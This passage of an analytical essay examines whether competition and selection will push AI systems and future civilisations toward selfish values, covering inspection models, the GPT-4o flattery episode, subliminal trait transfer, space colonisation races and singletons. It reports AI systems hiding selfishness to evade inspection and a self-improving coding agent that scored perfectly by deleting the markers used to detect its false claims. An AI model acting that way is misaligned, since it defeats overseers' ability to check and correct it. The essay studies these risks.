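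Now suppose that half the selfish systems can hide their selfishness. The population starts with 25 openly selfish systems, 25 hidden ones and 50 unselfish ones, and developers reduce the growth factor of only the openly selfish ones. After ten rounds, the openly selfish systems have fallen to 4% of the population, and the hidden ones have risen to 73%. Developers would think that domestication was working well. To remove the hidden systems' advantage, an inspection would have to catch and delete one in six of their successors each round.

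This is a very simple version of the model Cowen asked for, and it can support either side, depending on how much faster selfish systems spread, how often they can hide and how good inspections are. Nobody has measured any of these for advanced AI, so Hendrycks's confidence seems hard to justify. Boudry's does too, if it rests on how tame current models look.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

An episode involving OpenAI's GPT-4o shows users acting as a selective force. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, and later said this had probably contributed. Users had rewarded a system for pleasing them, as Cowen expected, and the result was the yes-man that Hendrycks had warned about. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days,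 as Boudry would predict.

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that AI systems might acquire a "fanbase" that would resist attempts to shut them down. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, including some who saw the older model as a companion. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers and also made GPT-5 warmer, but it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Being likeable helped GPT-4o last a few more months and pass some of its manner to a successor, but OpenAI still decided which models to keep and which traits to reproduce.

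The evidence for retention is stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on text from its own R1 model. Traits can therefore pass between rival companies' products, as well as from one version to the next. They can also pass unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model and mostly vanished when they did not. Developers who select only on visible traits may therefore copy others without knowing it.

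Control over reproduction is harder to assess. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests to select which versions to keep. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses, by about 1%. AI systems have since taken on much more of AI development. Boudry's criterion can still be met if people set the goals and approve the results, but each decision they hand over to AI makes it less clear that AI remains domesticated.

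Experiments with populations of agents have produced mixed results. In 2025 researchers from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Over many rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate test, the researchers tried to select for agents that did not falsely claim to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. Although people chose the criteria in both tests, selection in the second produced an agent that met the criteria without behaving as they wanted.

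Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an experiment in late 2024 that gave a more hopeful result for one model. Their agents could give resources to one another, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The most successful agents passed their strategies to the next generation. Groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups based on GPT-4o did not. The same selection process can therefore lead to different results with different models. This offers people only limited reassurance, because Hendrycks already expects AI systems to cooperate with one another.

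These cases support his claims about variation and retention much better than his claim about selfishness. They show selection for pleasing people and for passing tests, both of which can go wrong. None shows a population of AI systems becoming more hostile to humans because hostile systems spread faster.

### Fitness and power

Neither Hendrycks's paper nor its restatement in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the power-seeking theorems. Hendrycks cites Omohundro's informal argument when discussing self-preservation and a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith when discussing power-seeking. His paper nevertheless mixes claims about selection with claims about what helps an agent reach its goals.

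The claim that a system is more likely to last if it is hard to switch off relies only on selection, so it would hold even for a system without goals. Hendrycks writes that many AI systems will learn to preserve themselves because they can't achieve their goals otherwise. This argument relies on instrumental convergence and doesn't require any system to outcompete another. He combines the two arguments when he says that a system with more resources will do its owner's work better, so people will adopt it more widely. That claim would fail if the extra resources did not improve the work, or if owners noticed the system seeking power and chose another.

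Hendrycks and colleagues keep these ideas further apart, discussing evolution in a chapter on the AI race and power-seeking in a chapter on rogue AI systems. In the latter, they use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee.

Hendrycks also explains in his appendix why selfishness in his sense need not involve seeking power. An agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that gives some of them away to create offspring. It may do better still by making its offspring slightly different from itself, so that one weakness can't destroy them all, and by sacrificing itself if that saves enough of them. Like Hanson's colonists and Shulman's superorganisms, a successful lineage might consist of members that don't try to survive. The shutdown theorem does not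 cover such lineages because it concerns a single agent with no copies.

This is a useful correction to the "less optimistic story" earlier in Hendrycks's paper, in which the most successful AI systems are deceptive, power-seeking and self-preserving. If those traits sometimes reduce fitness, he has to show that they increase it in the markets and armies where AI systems will compete.

Hendrycks calls his alternative to instrumental convergence "fitness convergence". AI systems that can edit their values might choose to value their own spread above everything else, and those that kept any other value would lose to them. In many accounts, an AI system that wants only to make paperclips takes over the world, but Hendrycks thinks it would do badly against rivals without such a senseless obsession. That follows if the system spends resources on paperclips while it is still competing. A more patient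 system could wait to make any until it was secure, and meanwhile grow as fast as a rival that valued only growth.

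## What it costs a competitor to keep other values

If agents with kinder aims can wait as the patient paperclip maker does, competition will favour patience without changing their aims. In the futures that Bostrom and Hendrycks fear, waiting is not enough, because an agent that cares about anything besides its own spread keeps diverting resources from expansion. Even a small diversion, repeated often enough, reduces the agent's share of the world to almost nothing.

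How long the payments last can matter more than how large they are. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and could both grow at 3% a year. One spends a tenth of its wealth at the start on recording and protecting its values, then grows at the full rate. Its share of the total drops to 47% and stays there. If it instead gives up a tenth of its growth every year, its share is about 5% after 1,000 years and still falling.

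### Who ends up with the wealth

When Hanson set up his colonisation model, he cited two economic papers in which selection shapes preferences. In one of them, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) asked which investors would eventually own a market. In each round, chance picks one of several outcomes, and each asset pays only if its own outcome occurs. Investors save some fraction of their wealth and divide the savings among the assets. The people who hold the winning asset split the payout in proportion to what they put in. For two investors *i* and *j*, the ratio of their wealth therefore changes from one round to the next by the factor

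(sᵢ × aᵢ) / (sⱼ × aⱼ)

where *s* is the fraction of wealth an investor saves and *a* is the fraction of those savings placed on the outcome that occurred.

Suppose the outcomes are the two sides of a fair coin. Iris puts half her savings on each side, and Joe puts 70% of his on heads and the rest on tails. If they save at the same rate, one head and one tail raise Iris's wealth relative to Joe's by a factor of 0.25/0.21, or about 1.19. After ten heads and ten tails, the ratio has risen almost sixfold. With equal saving rates, the investor whose bets match the true odds eventually holds nearly all the wealth. But Joe can make up for bad judgement by saving more, and if he saves 99% of his wealth each round while Iris saves 90% of hers, he slowly pulls ahead.

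The formula does not depend on what the savings are for. A miser and a woman saving to build a cathedral do equally well if they save and bet alike, so this kind of competition selects for patience and good judgement, not for love of money. But patience protects the woman's share only until she starts paying her builders. She then saves less than the miser and her share begins to fall, so if the contest never ends, she can keep her share only by never building the cathedral.

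Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart (1990) studied families instead of investors. In their model, clans pass on attitudes to saving, work and childbearing, and limited resources restrict how many people the economy can support. Selection favours clans that discount the future only at the rate the population grows. If the population is constant, these clans do not discount the future at all, because a clan that consumes its capital leaves less for raising later members. This agrees with Hanson's result that colonists are infinitely patient about returns that keep up with the wave. However, Blume and Easley measure success by wealth, while Hansson and Stuart measure it by descendants, so a clan that saved heavily but had no children could succeed in Blume and Easley's model and die out in Hansson and Stuart's.

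Hanson also used Blume and Easley's work to argue that selection would make colonists almost indifferent to risks facing any single seed. For example, a gamble might multiply the stake by either 2.5 or 0.3, with equal probability. An investor who stakes everything on it twice, winning once and losing once, has only 75% of the original wealth left. A lineage with a thousand distant colonies, each taking its own gamble, grows by about 40% a round because the wins and losses average out. A lineage that refused the gamble to avoid losing particular colonies would fall behind. Hanson thought this reasoning was weaker for dangers that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilisation's wave.

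### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The cathedral builder's problem disappears if the contest has an end, and Shulman argued in 2012 that the race for space has one. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could race to the most distant galaxies within reach and create the happy lives afterwards.

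Shulman roughly estimated how much carrying this plan would slow a probe. A self-replicating probe would need an AI system, star charts and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that data, and could be as simple as an order to obey later commands sent behind the front. Since the engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data storage, Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, or less than four days at the speed of light, which would matter less than variation in the distances between stars.

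The race would still waste some resources. Locusts left behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems to give the leaders a tiny push, and the Eudaimonians would at first do the same wherever they gained more than they lost by it. As the universe filled up, there would be fewer places left to win, so the Eudaimonians could cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. If the two sides split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it to themselves.

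The probes might also have experiences. If running out of energy felt like starving, a race with enormous losses could contain a great deal of misery before any happy lives began. Shulman discounts this because probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for minds. That limits suffering in flight, but it does not apply to minds that manage colonies during the race.

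### One wave or two spheres

Hanson concludes that even the slightest advantage in speed eventually decides who holds the front. Shulman's conclusion seems to contradict this, but much of the difference comes from their assumptions about where the competitors start.

If two civilisations start far apart, each fills its own sphere. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a civilisation that expands 1% faster has only about 3% more space. But if two lineages travel in the same wave, the faster one gains a light-year on the other for every 100 it travels. After 800 light-years it is one 8-light-year hop ahead, and from then on it reaches the empty stars first, so the slower lineage keeps its old colonies but gains no new ones.

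Shulman's neighbours fall between these cases. Suppose they start 10 light-years apart and their probes can fly straight past occupied stars. A point in space goes to whichever civilisation reaches it first. If one is 1% slower, the places it reaches first form a sphere only about 1,000 light-years across, and the faster civilisation takes everything outside. The farthest point of that sphere lies at a distance of roughly

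starting gap / fractional speed penalty

from the slower civilisation's home. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, this is 10 trillion light-years. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach long before that, since only those within some billions of light-years are accessible. The two civilisations would therefore divide the reachable universe almost equally.

By the same calculation, Shulman's guess could be too low by a factor of about a thousand before his conclusion failed. If the farthest reachable galaxies are 10 billion light-years away, the Eudaimonians can get there before the Locusts enclose them as long as their penalty is below about one part in a billion. A data file might keep the penalty below that limit, but stopping to enjoy each star for even a few years in every million would not.

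### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a more general version of the hope that good values can keep up. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in the board game Hex can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1% each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry they should all end up with equal amounts, and humans keep 99%. Christiano assumes that a group of humans can match any strategy an equally well-resourced AI could use to influence the long-run future. The humans must also be able to decide later what to do with their influence, since they don't yet know what they will want.

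Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most direct is that people might not know how to build AI systems that both serve them and compete as well as unaligned ones. A system that defers to its users may have to carry out their short-sighted instructions, while its rival plans as well as it can. People also have bodies, so they must spend resources surviving things that would not harm a machine. They could protect themselves by hiding in sealed bunkers and refusing to listen to anyone who might manipulate them, but most want to stay in touch with the world. They also want many things besides influence over the distant future.

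The symmetry argument fails in a different way if one side's gain is not simply the other's loss. Small groups can benefit when larger ones spend resources on preventing human extinction, without contributing themselves. Some groups may want their rivals to have less, and may be willing to destroy resources or threaten to.

In 2026 Wei Dai, who had discussed Christiano's post when it appeared, illustrated this second kind of failure with a small game. Players A and B compete, and at most one can win. B values its own victory at 3 and any other result at 0. A also values its own victory at 3, but values B's victory at 2 and a result in which both lose at 0. A moves first, and has three options:

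- It can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose.
- It can surrender, so that B wins.
- It can pass, in which case B gets the same three options, with the button now giving B the 60% chance. If B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If B gets its turn, it will press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. So if A passes, B has a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 1.2 to A. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same button and A moves first, but B wins because A prefers B's success to risking ruin for both. If A valued B's success below 1.8, it would press.

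Ryan Greenblatt replied that if alignment were almost completely solved, this problem would mostly disappear for people who care about the very long run, because they want resources, and one group's share is mostly another's loss. He allowed a few exceptions, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space falls to a lower energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Even an agent with few resources might be able to threaten to trigger it unless someone policed everywhere to prevent it. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thought few of the parties would have values like the Locusts'.

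Wei Dai's game shows why easy negotiation may not be enough. Nobody presses the button, and no other outcome would be better for both players, but the more caring player, A, gives way. A still gets two-thirds of what its own victory would have been worth. The example is good evidence that decency can reduce an agent's influence, but weaker evidence that the agent would lose everything it values.

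### Burning energy for speed

Their exchange then turned to whether a race to colonise space would destroy much of the resources at stake. Wei Dai thought Hanson's model had shown something close to a tragedy of the commons, in which colonists use up resources to beat one another. Greenblatt's understanding was that a civilisation could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed using a small fraction of its resources, so using more would gain it very little. He added that he was not very confident and hadn't looked into it seriously.

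Wei Dai answered with a passage written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed to speed up a probe rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light. That is correct, but it can support either side. At 99% of the speed of light, a probe's kinetic energy is about 6 times the energy contained in its mass. At 99.9%, it is about 21 times, and a journey of 100,000 light-years takes 910 years less. At 99.99%, it is about 70 times, and the journey is only another 90 years shorter.

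Cutting 90 years from the trip could still be decisive, since an unclaimed star goes to whoever lands first. But colonists need time to collect the extra energy. If that takes a century, the faster probe arrives ten years after the slower one. This limits how much a colony can usefully burn, unless it can release a star's energy very quickly. Wei Dai suggested that colonists might do this by feeding matter to small black holes, which in theory give off radiation as they evaporate. Colonies in the middle of settled space would then have fuel to burn and new targets within range.

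After another participant complained that the passage lacked numbers, Wei Dai agreed that it was inconclusive and offered a toy model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount *c* of its first galaxy on the contest and wins a share of the second in proportion to its spending:

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

When each player spends 0.25 galaxies, half of what it owns, neither can do better by changing only its own spending. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If both had spent almost nothing, they would still have split it equally and finished with nearly 1 each.

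More competitors make the waste worse. If ten players each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, the same formula has each of them use up 0.09 of the galaxy, or 90% of it in total. But the model assumes that using more resources always wins a larger share. That seems doubtful for resources used to gain speed, because of the diminishing returns, but more plausible for extra ships sent to fight over each star, which Wei Dai also mentioned.

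A participant who had studied the question the year before had thought that an uncoordinated race would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources, but now put the chance at about 30%. The participant noted that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction is lost, which could be less than a millionth. A star like the sun, for example, shines for about 10 billion years, so colonists who used all of its light for 100,000 years while the front crossed the galaxy would consume only one part in 100,000 of its lifetime output. The participant also raised Armstrong and Sandberg's few-generations objection, which seemed stronger for travel within the galaxy than between galaxies.

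On present evidence, a race decided by speed alone would probably waste much less than the title of Hanson's paper suggests. A race decided by fighting is harder to assess, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have worked it out.

### Values that can't wait

Even if an agent loses almost nothing by waiting, some values give it no reason to expand. Jim Buhler, who wrote a series of essays in 2023 on the values of expanding civilisations, argued that values favouring expansion should be more common among civilisations that spread widely than among civilisations in general. Shulman's argument that Eudaimonians and Locusts expand equally fast is a natural reply, but it applies only to civilisations that have a use for distant galaxies.

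Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can always use more resources, while someone who wants to preserve one beautiful valley may need only enough to protect it. Buhler suggested that concern about suffering might also lose out, because people who mainly want to prevent suffering have less to gain from filling space with new life. Some of them might expand anyway to keep crueller civilisations out, so the effect could be smaller than he feared. Still, delaying spending protects aims that benefit from ever more resources much better than it protects contentment or caution.

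Rules of conduct are even harder to postpone. In Hendrycks's example of two companies, the law-abiding AI system can't put off obeying the law until it has won, because it would no longer be law-abiding. The same is true of honesty, keeping promises and refusing to threaten innocent people. If such rules reduce growth, they do so throughout the contest.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the general question in *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), where locusts again stand for value systems that consume whatever they can. The answer depends partly on how much of goodness lies in what agents eventually build, and how much in how they treat one another along the way. A civilisation that lied, stole and threatened for a billion years to fill the universe with happy lives would have kept only part of what people usually mean by good values.

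Many ordinary pleasures can't wait either. A parent who puts off spending time with their children until the family business is secure may find that the children have grown up. Digital minds could store copies of themselves and resume later, but people alive today could not, and most care more about their own lives than distant galaxies. In Blume and Easley's terms, they have low saving rates, so they would lose wealth to more patient investors even if everyone had the same long-term ideals.

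### Keeping what was won

Delayed spending works only if the winners can eventually stop competing. Suppose the Eudaimonians reach half of all the galaxies and then turn their factories into concert halls. If the Locusts can then take those galaxies by force, the contest has not ended. The Eudaimonians are again at a lasting disadvantage, because the resources they put into concert halls could have gone into warships.

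Hanson's stay-behind colonists could hold their oases because defending them took few resources. Distance would help keep it that way, since an attacker has to carry weapons between stars, while the defender can use everything already there.

Defense may be harder, however, if the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy are huge, fragile, and unable to dodge incoming projectiles. Defenders would then have to give up some efficiency to stay safe, possibly a great deal. An attacker might also set off a destructive chain reaction, perhaps by making a star explode or collapsing it into a black hole. If Locusts could gain by doing this, the Eudaimonians' holdings would be much less secure.

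Insecurity is a bigger problem for plans that take longer. A civilisation might want to save its energy for trillions of years, since computing will take less energy when the universe is colder, but this would require peace for the whole period. If it expected an attack, it could use the energy sooner and still create some happy lives, though fewer. Weakening property rights would therefore reduce what patient agents can achieve before eliminating it. A central power might enforce those rights, but only if the competitors first agreed to one or had one imposed on them.

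### Copying aims that nobody is using

The last requirement is that the colonists at the end of the race still want what the founders wanted. Shulman thought this would be much easier for computers than for animals, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes. The number of generations also matters. In the earlier example of 8-light-year hops, colonists need 12,500 generations to cross the galaxy. If one colony in 10,000 loses its founders' aims in each generation, only about 29% of lineages still have them when they reach the other side. If the rate is one in a million, almost 99% do. With only two generations, 98% would keep those aims even at an error rate of 1%.

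Selection would not make these losses worse during the race, because forgetting about happy lives does not make a colony expand faster. A colony that started spending too early would fall behind, which helps keep the others disciplined.

But competition doesn't preserve the founders' final aims either, because those aims have no effect on behaviour until the race is over. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes over generations, since blind individuals do no worse there. An instruction to create happy lives could decay in the same way, much as Redwood suspected that the unused parts of a schemer's reasoning might disappear in training. Error-correcting codes can keep the text of the instruction intact for billions of years, but minds that have spent that time learning how to win may no longer understand "happy" as the founders did.

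## Whether coordination could end the competition

Saving resources until the competition is over helps an agent only if the competition ends. Bostrom doubted that it would end by itself with much of value left. He argued that if competition would by default lead to a world without conscious or enjoyable lives, people could prevent this only by controlling what competition rewards, and that only a singleton could keep such control.

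### From local failure to global control

Bostrom considers two remedies. People could prevent fitness-maximising agents from arising, or change society so that eudaemonic agents become the fittest.

Prevention faces the same problem that made Bostrom doubt markets could preserve eudaemonic values. Some people already want to maximise their fitness, and others could come to want this later. He sees no practical and ethical way to make the first group disappear. To stop anyone from joining them, a society might have to ban all experiments and reorganisation, and he considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He would use prevention only in clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

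Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help determine which kinds of people and organisations spread, so Bostrom rejects the complaint that changing what society rewards means propping up the weak. A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions, but that would also stop the most useful outsourcing. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds at rates that let those minds thrive. Non-eudaemonic agents could carry on as before if they didn't threaten the eudaemonic minds' resources.

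Suppose a country contains two equally rich groups, a eudaemonic one whose wealth grows at 2% a year and another whose wealth grows at 3%. If the government takes 0.5% of the faster group's wealth each year and gives it to the slower one, both grow at 2.5% and the eudaemonic group keeps half of the country's wealth. But if a neighbouring country starts equally rich and everyone's wealth there grows at 3%, it pulls ahead. After 500 years the taxing country has about 8% of the two countries' combined wealth, and after 1,000 years it has less than 1%.

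Bostrom concludes from cases like this one that control has to cover every power that could outgrow the rest. A local power can control selection among its own citizens, but selection then resumes among the powers themselves and favours those that put output first. A local policy escapes this only if it also maximises the country's total output, and he thinks special help for eudaemonic activities would not do that.

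Local policy can still achieve a lot before it fails. In the example, the eudaemonic group has 4% of the two countries' wealth after 500 years, compared with about 0.25% without the tax. A more modest policy would last longer. If the group started with only a tenth of its country's wealth, a tax of 0.1% would keep it at a tenth. The country would then grow at 2.9% and lose its share of the two countries' wealth much more gradually. Bostrom's argument is about the long run, but he points out that it could arrive quickly among uploads that copy themselves in hours.

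Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code, if it includes provisions for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most people's lives alone and allow experiments, since it could step in later if one went wrong. He thinks better surveillance or lie detection might help a singleton form, as might a series of disasters that showed the dangers of a divided world.

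### Assadi's three conditions

To test the step from local failure to global control, Assadi asked what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He did not define such a future as bad. His historical example was the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody at the time could have coordinated a different outcome.

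He names three conditions, any of which might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

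Assadi does not defend particular numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 70% would get a lower bound of about 29%, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. For the bound to fall below 1% with all three conditions treated as equally likely, each would need about a 79% chance of appearing if the earlier ones did not. The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist but fail to control competition.

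Strong coordination sometimes happens without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another, so they needed no outside authority. States have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Larger bargains often fail because the parties can't verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises. Assadi discusses remedies such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. He also describes a 2015 contest that gives a reason for doubt. Programmers wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection, and the software had to look honest while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material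 pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Bostrom already counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so coordination strong enough to work would not be much of an exception to his claim. Defensive advantage is a real exception. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did not have to compete with farmers. Similarly, if nobody could conquer the taxing country in the earlier example, its share would fall and it would lose the competition for unclaimed resources, but its people could keep what they had and live as they liked. If it could grow at 2.5% a year for 500 years, it would end up about 230,000 times as rich as at the start.

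So Bostrom's "only" is too strong, because if defence is easy enough, many separate communities could each control selection within their own borders. But Assadi does not know whether future technology will favour defence, and a community might also have to give up present consumption to reach safety. The expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but only after tens of billions of years.

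### Making an agreement last

Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether AI could make institutions last longer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. By "lock-in" they mean an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely, such as human extinction or a scattering of independent colonies that makes global coordination permanently impossible.

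"AGI and Lock-in" argues that past regimes fell for reasons that AGI could remove. Leaders died, successors held different values, soldiers rebelled and foreigners invaded. An institution run by AI systems could store its founders' values as whole minds and consult them on questions the founders never considered. If every soldier and official were an AI system aligned with the institution, nobody inside it would launch a coup.

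An AI system's values might still shift as it learned. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know, much as Shulman's superorganisms would replace tired workers from a saved template. It could also take a majority vote among many copies. If each of eleven copies independently gave a wrong answer one time in ten, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000. But voting would not help if all the copies shared the same misunderstanding. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any question that might change their values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

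Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They are more confident that it could store its values and resist attack than that it could keep AI systems faithful to those values. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, and they expect that failing to do so would probably leave misaligned systems in charge. Because they claim only that such an institution is feasible, their work supports Bostrom's view that a singleton could endure but does little to show that rival powers would agree to create one.

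AI might also help with the agreement, since countries that don't trust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. The philosopher William MacAskill says in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that both sides would need to verify that all the military and police AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty. That would require people to understand the inside of an AI system much better than they do now. The contest Assadi described shows how hard it can be to check even ordinary software.

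### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AI systems could act together to restrain selfish ones, an arrangement he calls an "AI Leviathan". He takes the name from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Selfishness would then bring AI systems no advantage, so selection would no longer favour it. AI police could also work at a scale that human inspectors could not, which matters if they had to catch one in six of the hidden selfish systems' successors every round, as in the earlier example.

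Hendrycks treats a Leviathan, a group of AI systems that polices the others, as one imperfect safeguard among several. The group would have to stay stronger than any alliance of the systems it restrained, and people would have to trust it. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to have good reasons to help each other and few reasons to include humans, so a Leviathan could keep peace among AI systems while neglecting people. If rival countries each built one, selection would resume among the Leviathans, as it does among countries in Bostrom's argument.

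### Binding distant colonies

Global control is much harder in space because a government can't quickly punish a colony many light-years away. Bostrom proposes giving every colonising probe a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that it must give its successors the same desire. Checks on new colonies would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of a defection would approach zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to do this.

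Bostrom calls this a technical problem, but solving it would require checks that reduce each colony's chance of defecting faster than the number of colonies grows. If the number of colonies doubles each generation while each colony's chance of defecting halves, the chance of at least one defection per generation stays about the same. If that chance is one in 1,000, there is about a 63% chance of at least one defection within 1,000 generations. Long flights would help by reducing the number of generations, and a loyal neighbour might stop a defector before it spread.

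Hanson is much less hopeful. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he points out that one sustained failure can undo all the successes, and that the problem gets worse as colonies become more numerous, distant and advanced. Waiting for approval from a distant capital would also make government extremely slow. He still expects a strong world government within a few centuries, partly because people already want one to manage competition, population and changing values. But he thinks its rulers might see that independent colonies would threaten everything they had achieved, and ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit.

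A ban on expansion would be a large sacrifice for a plan that Bostrom hoped would keep a race from wasting the resources of space. It would also leave the civilisation at a disadvantage if it ever met another that had kept expanding. Hanson thinks such a meeting might be a billion years away, so he expects rulers to care more about nearer problems.

### Decay and permanent oppression

Hanson also doubts that central control would work well on Earth. He raises the problem of decay in his 2021 post *Will World Government Rot?* Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually replace them, legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, and older firms grow more slowly. Industries with few firms tend to innovate less than those with many. A world government would have no competitors to replace it if it decayed in the same way, and its mistakes would affect everyone at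 once.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Hanson notes that biospheres accumulate innovations even though individual organisms age, and he leaves open which of the two global governance resembles. He suggests that a simple, modular government might last better. Some inefficiency would not defeat Bostrom's purpose, because a singleton has no rivals to overtake it, but decay would if it weakened enforcement so much that competition returned.

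A government that didn't decay could be worse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world run by futarchy, a system he proposed in which people choose goals and betting markets help choose policies to achieve them. If that government aimed to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank towards extinction.

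Bostrom warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. So even if only a singleton could prevent the futures he feared, he treated what to do now as a separate question. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why a worldwide totalitarian state might be especially stable. Its citizens and officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind rival states. MacAskill adds that future rulers might not need surveillance, since they could design citizens who would never want to rebel.

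Rulers might not need permanent control at the start, either. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10% in every period, the government would eventually fall.

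The strongest reason to hesitate about creating a singleton is that the tools it would need to resist selection would also let it resist reform if its values were bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest building an institution that resists all changes except those people endorse, such as the results of voting or moral reflection. That would be better than fixing one generation's values forever, but somebody would still have to decide whose votes counted and what qualified as reflection.

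For this reason, Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising than world government. But he doubts that deliberate efforts would do much to prevent value erosion. If competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, a decision to stop competition may have little effect.

### Coordination in 2026

Bostrom's argument requires an arrangement that binds every serious competitor, changes what competition rewards, and lasts. The efforts of 2026 fall well short. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, but admitting evaluators does not oblige either company to slow down. On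 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord could make their work safer, but it does not cover foreign rivals, and NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed around the same time never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but one government's appointee cannot bind another country's developers. The United States and China have come closer to the required scope, because together they could in principle restrain most of the leading developers. In late September, Axios and Reuters reported, they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. These measures would let the two governments exchange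 warnings, but would not limit how fast either country develops AI.
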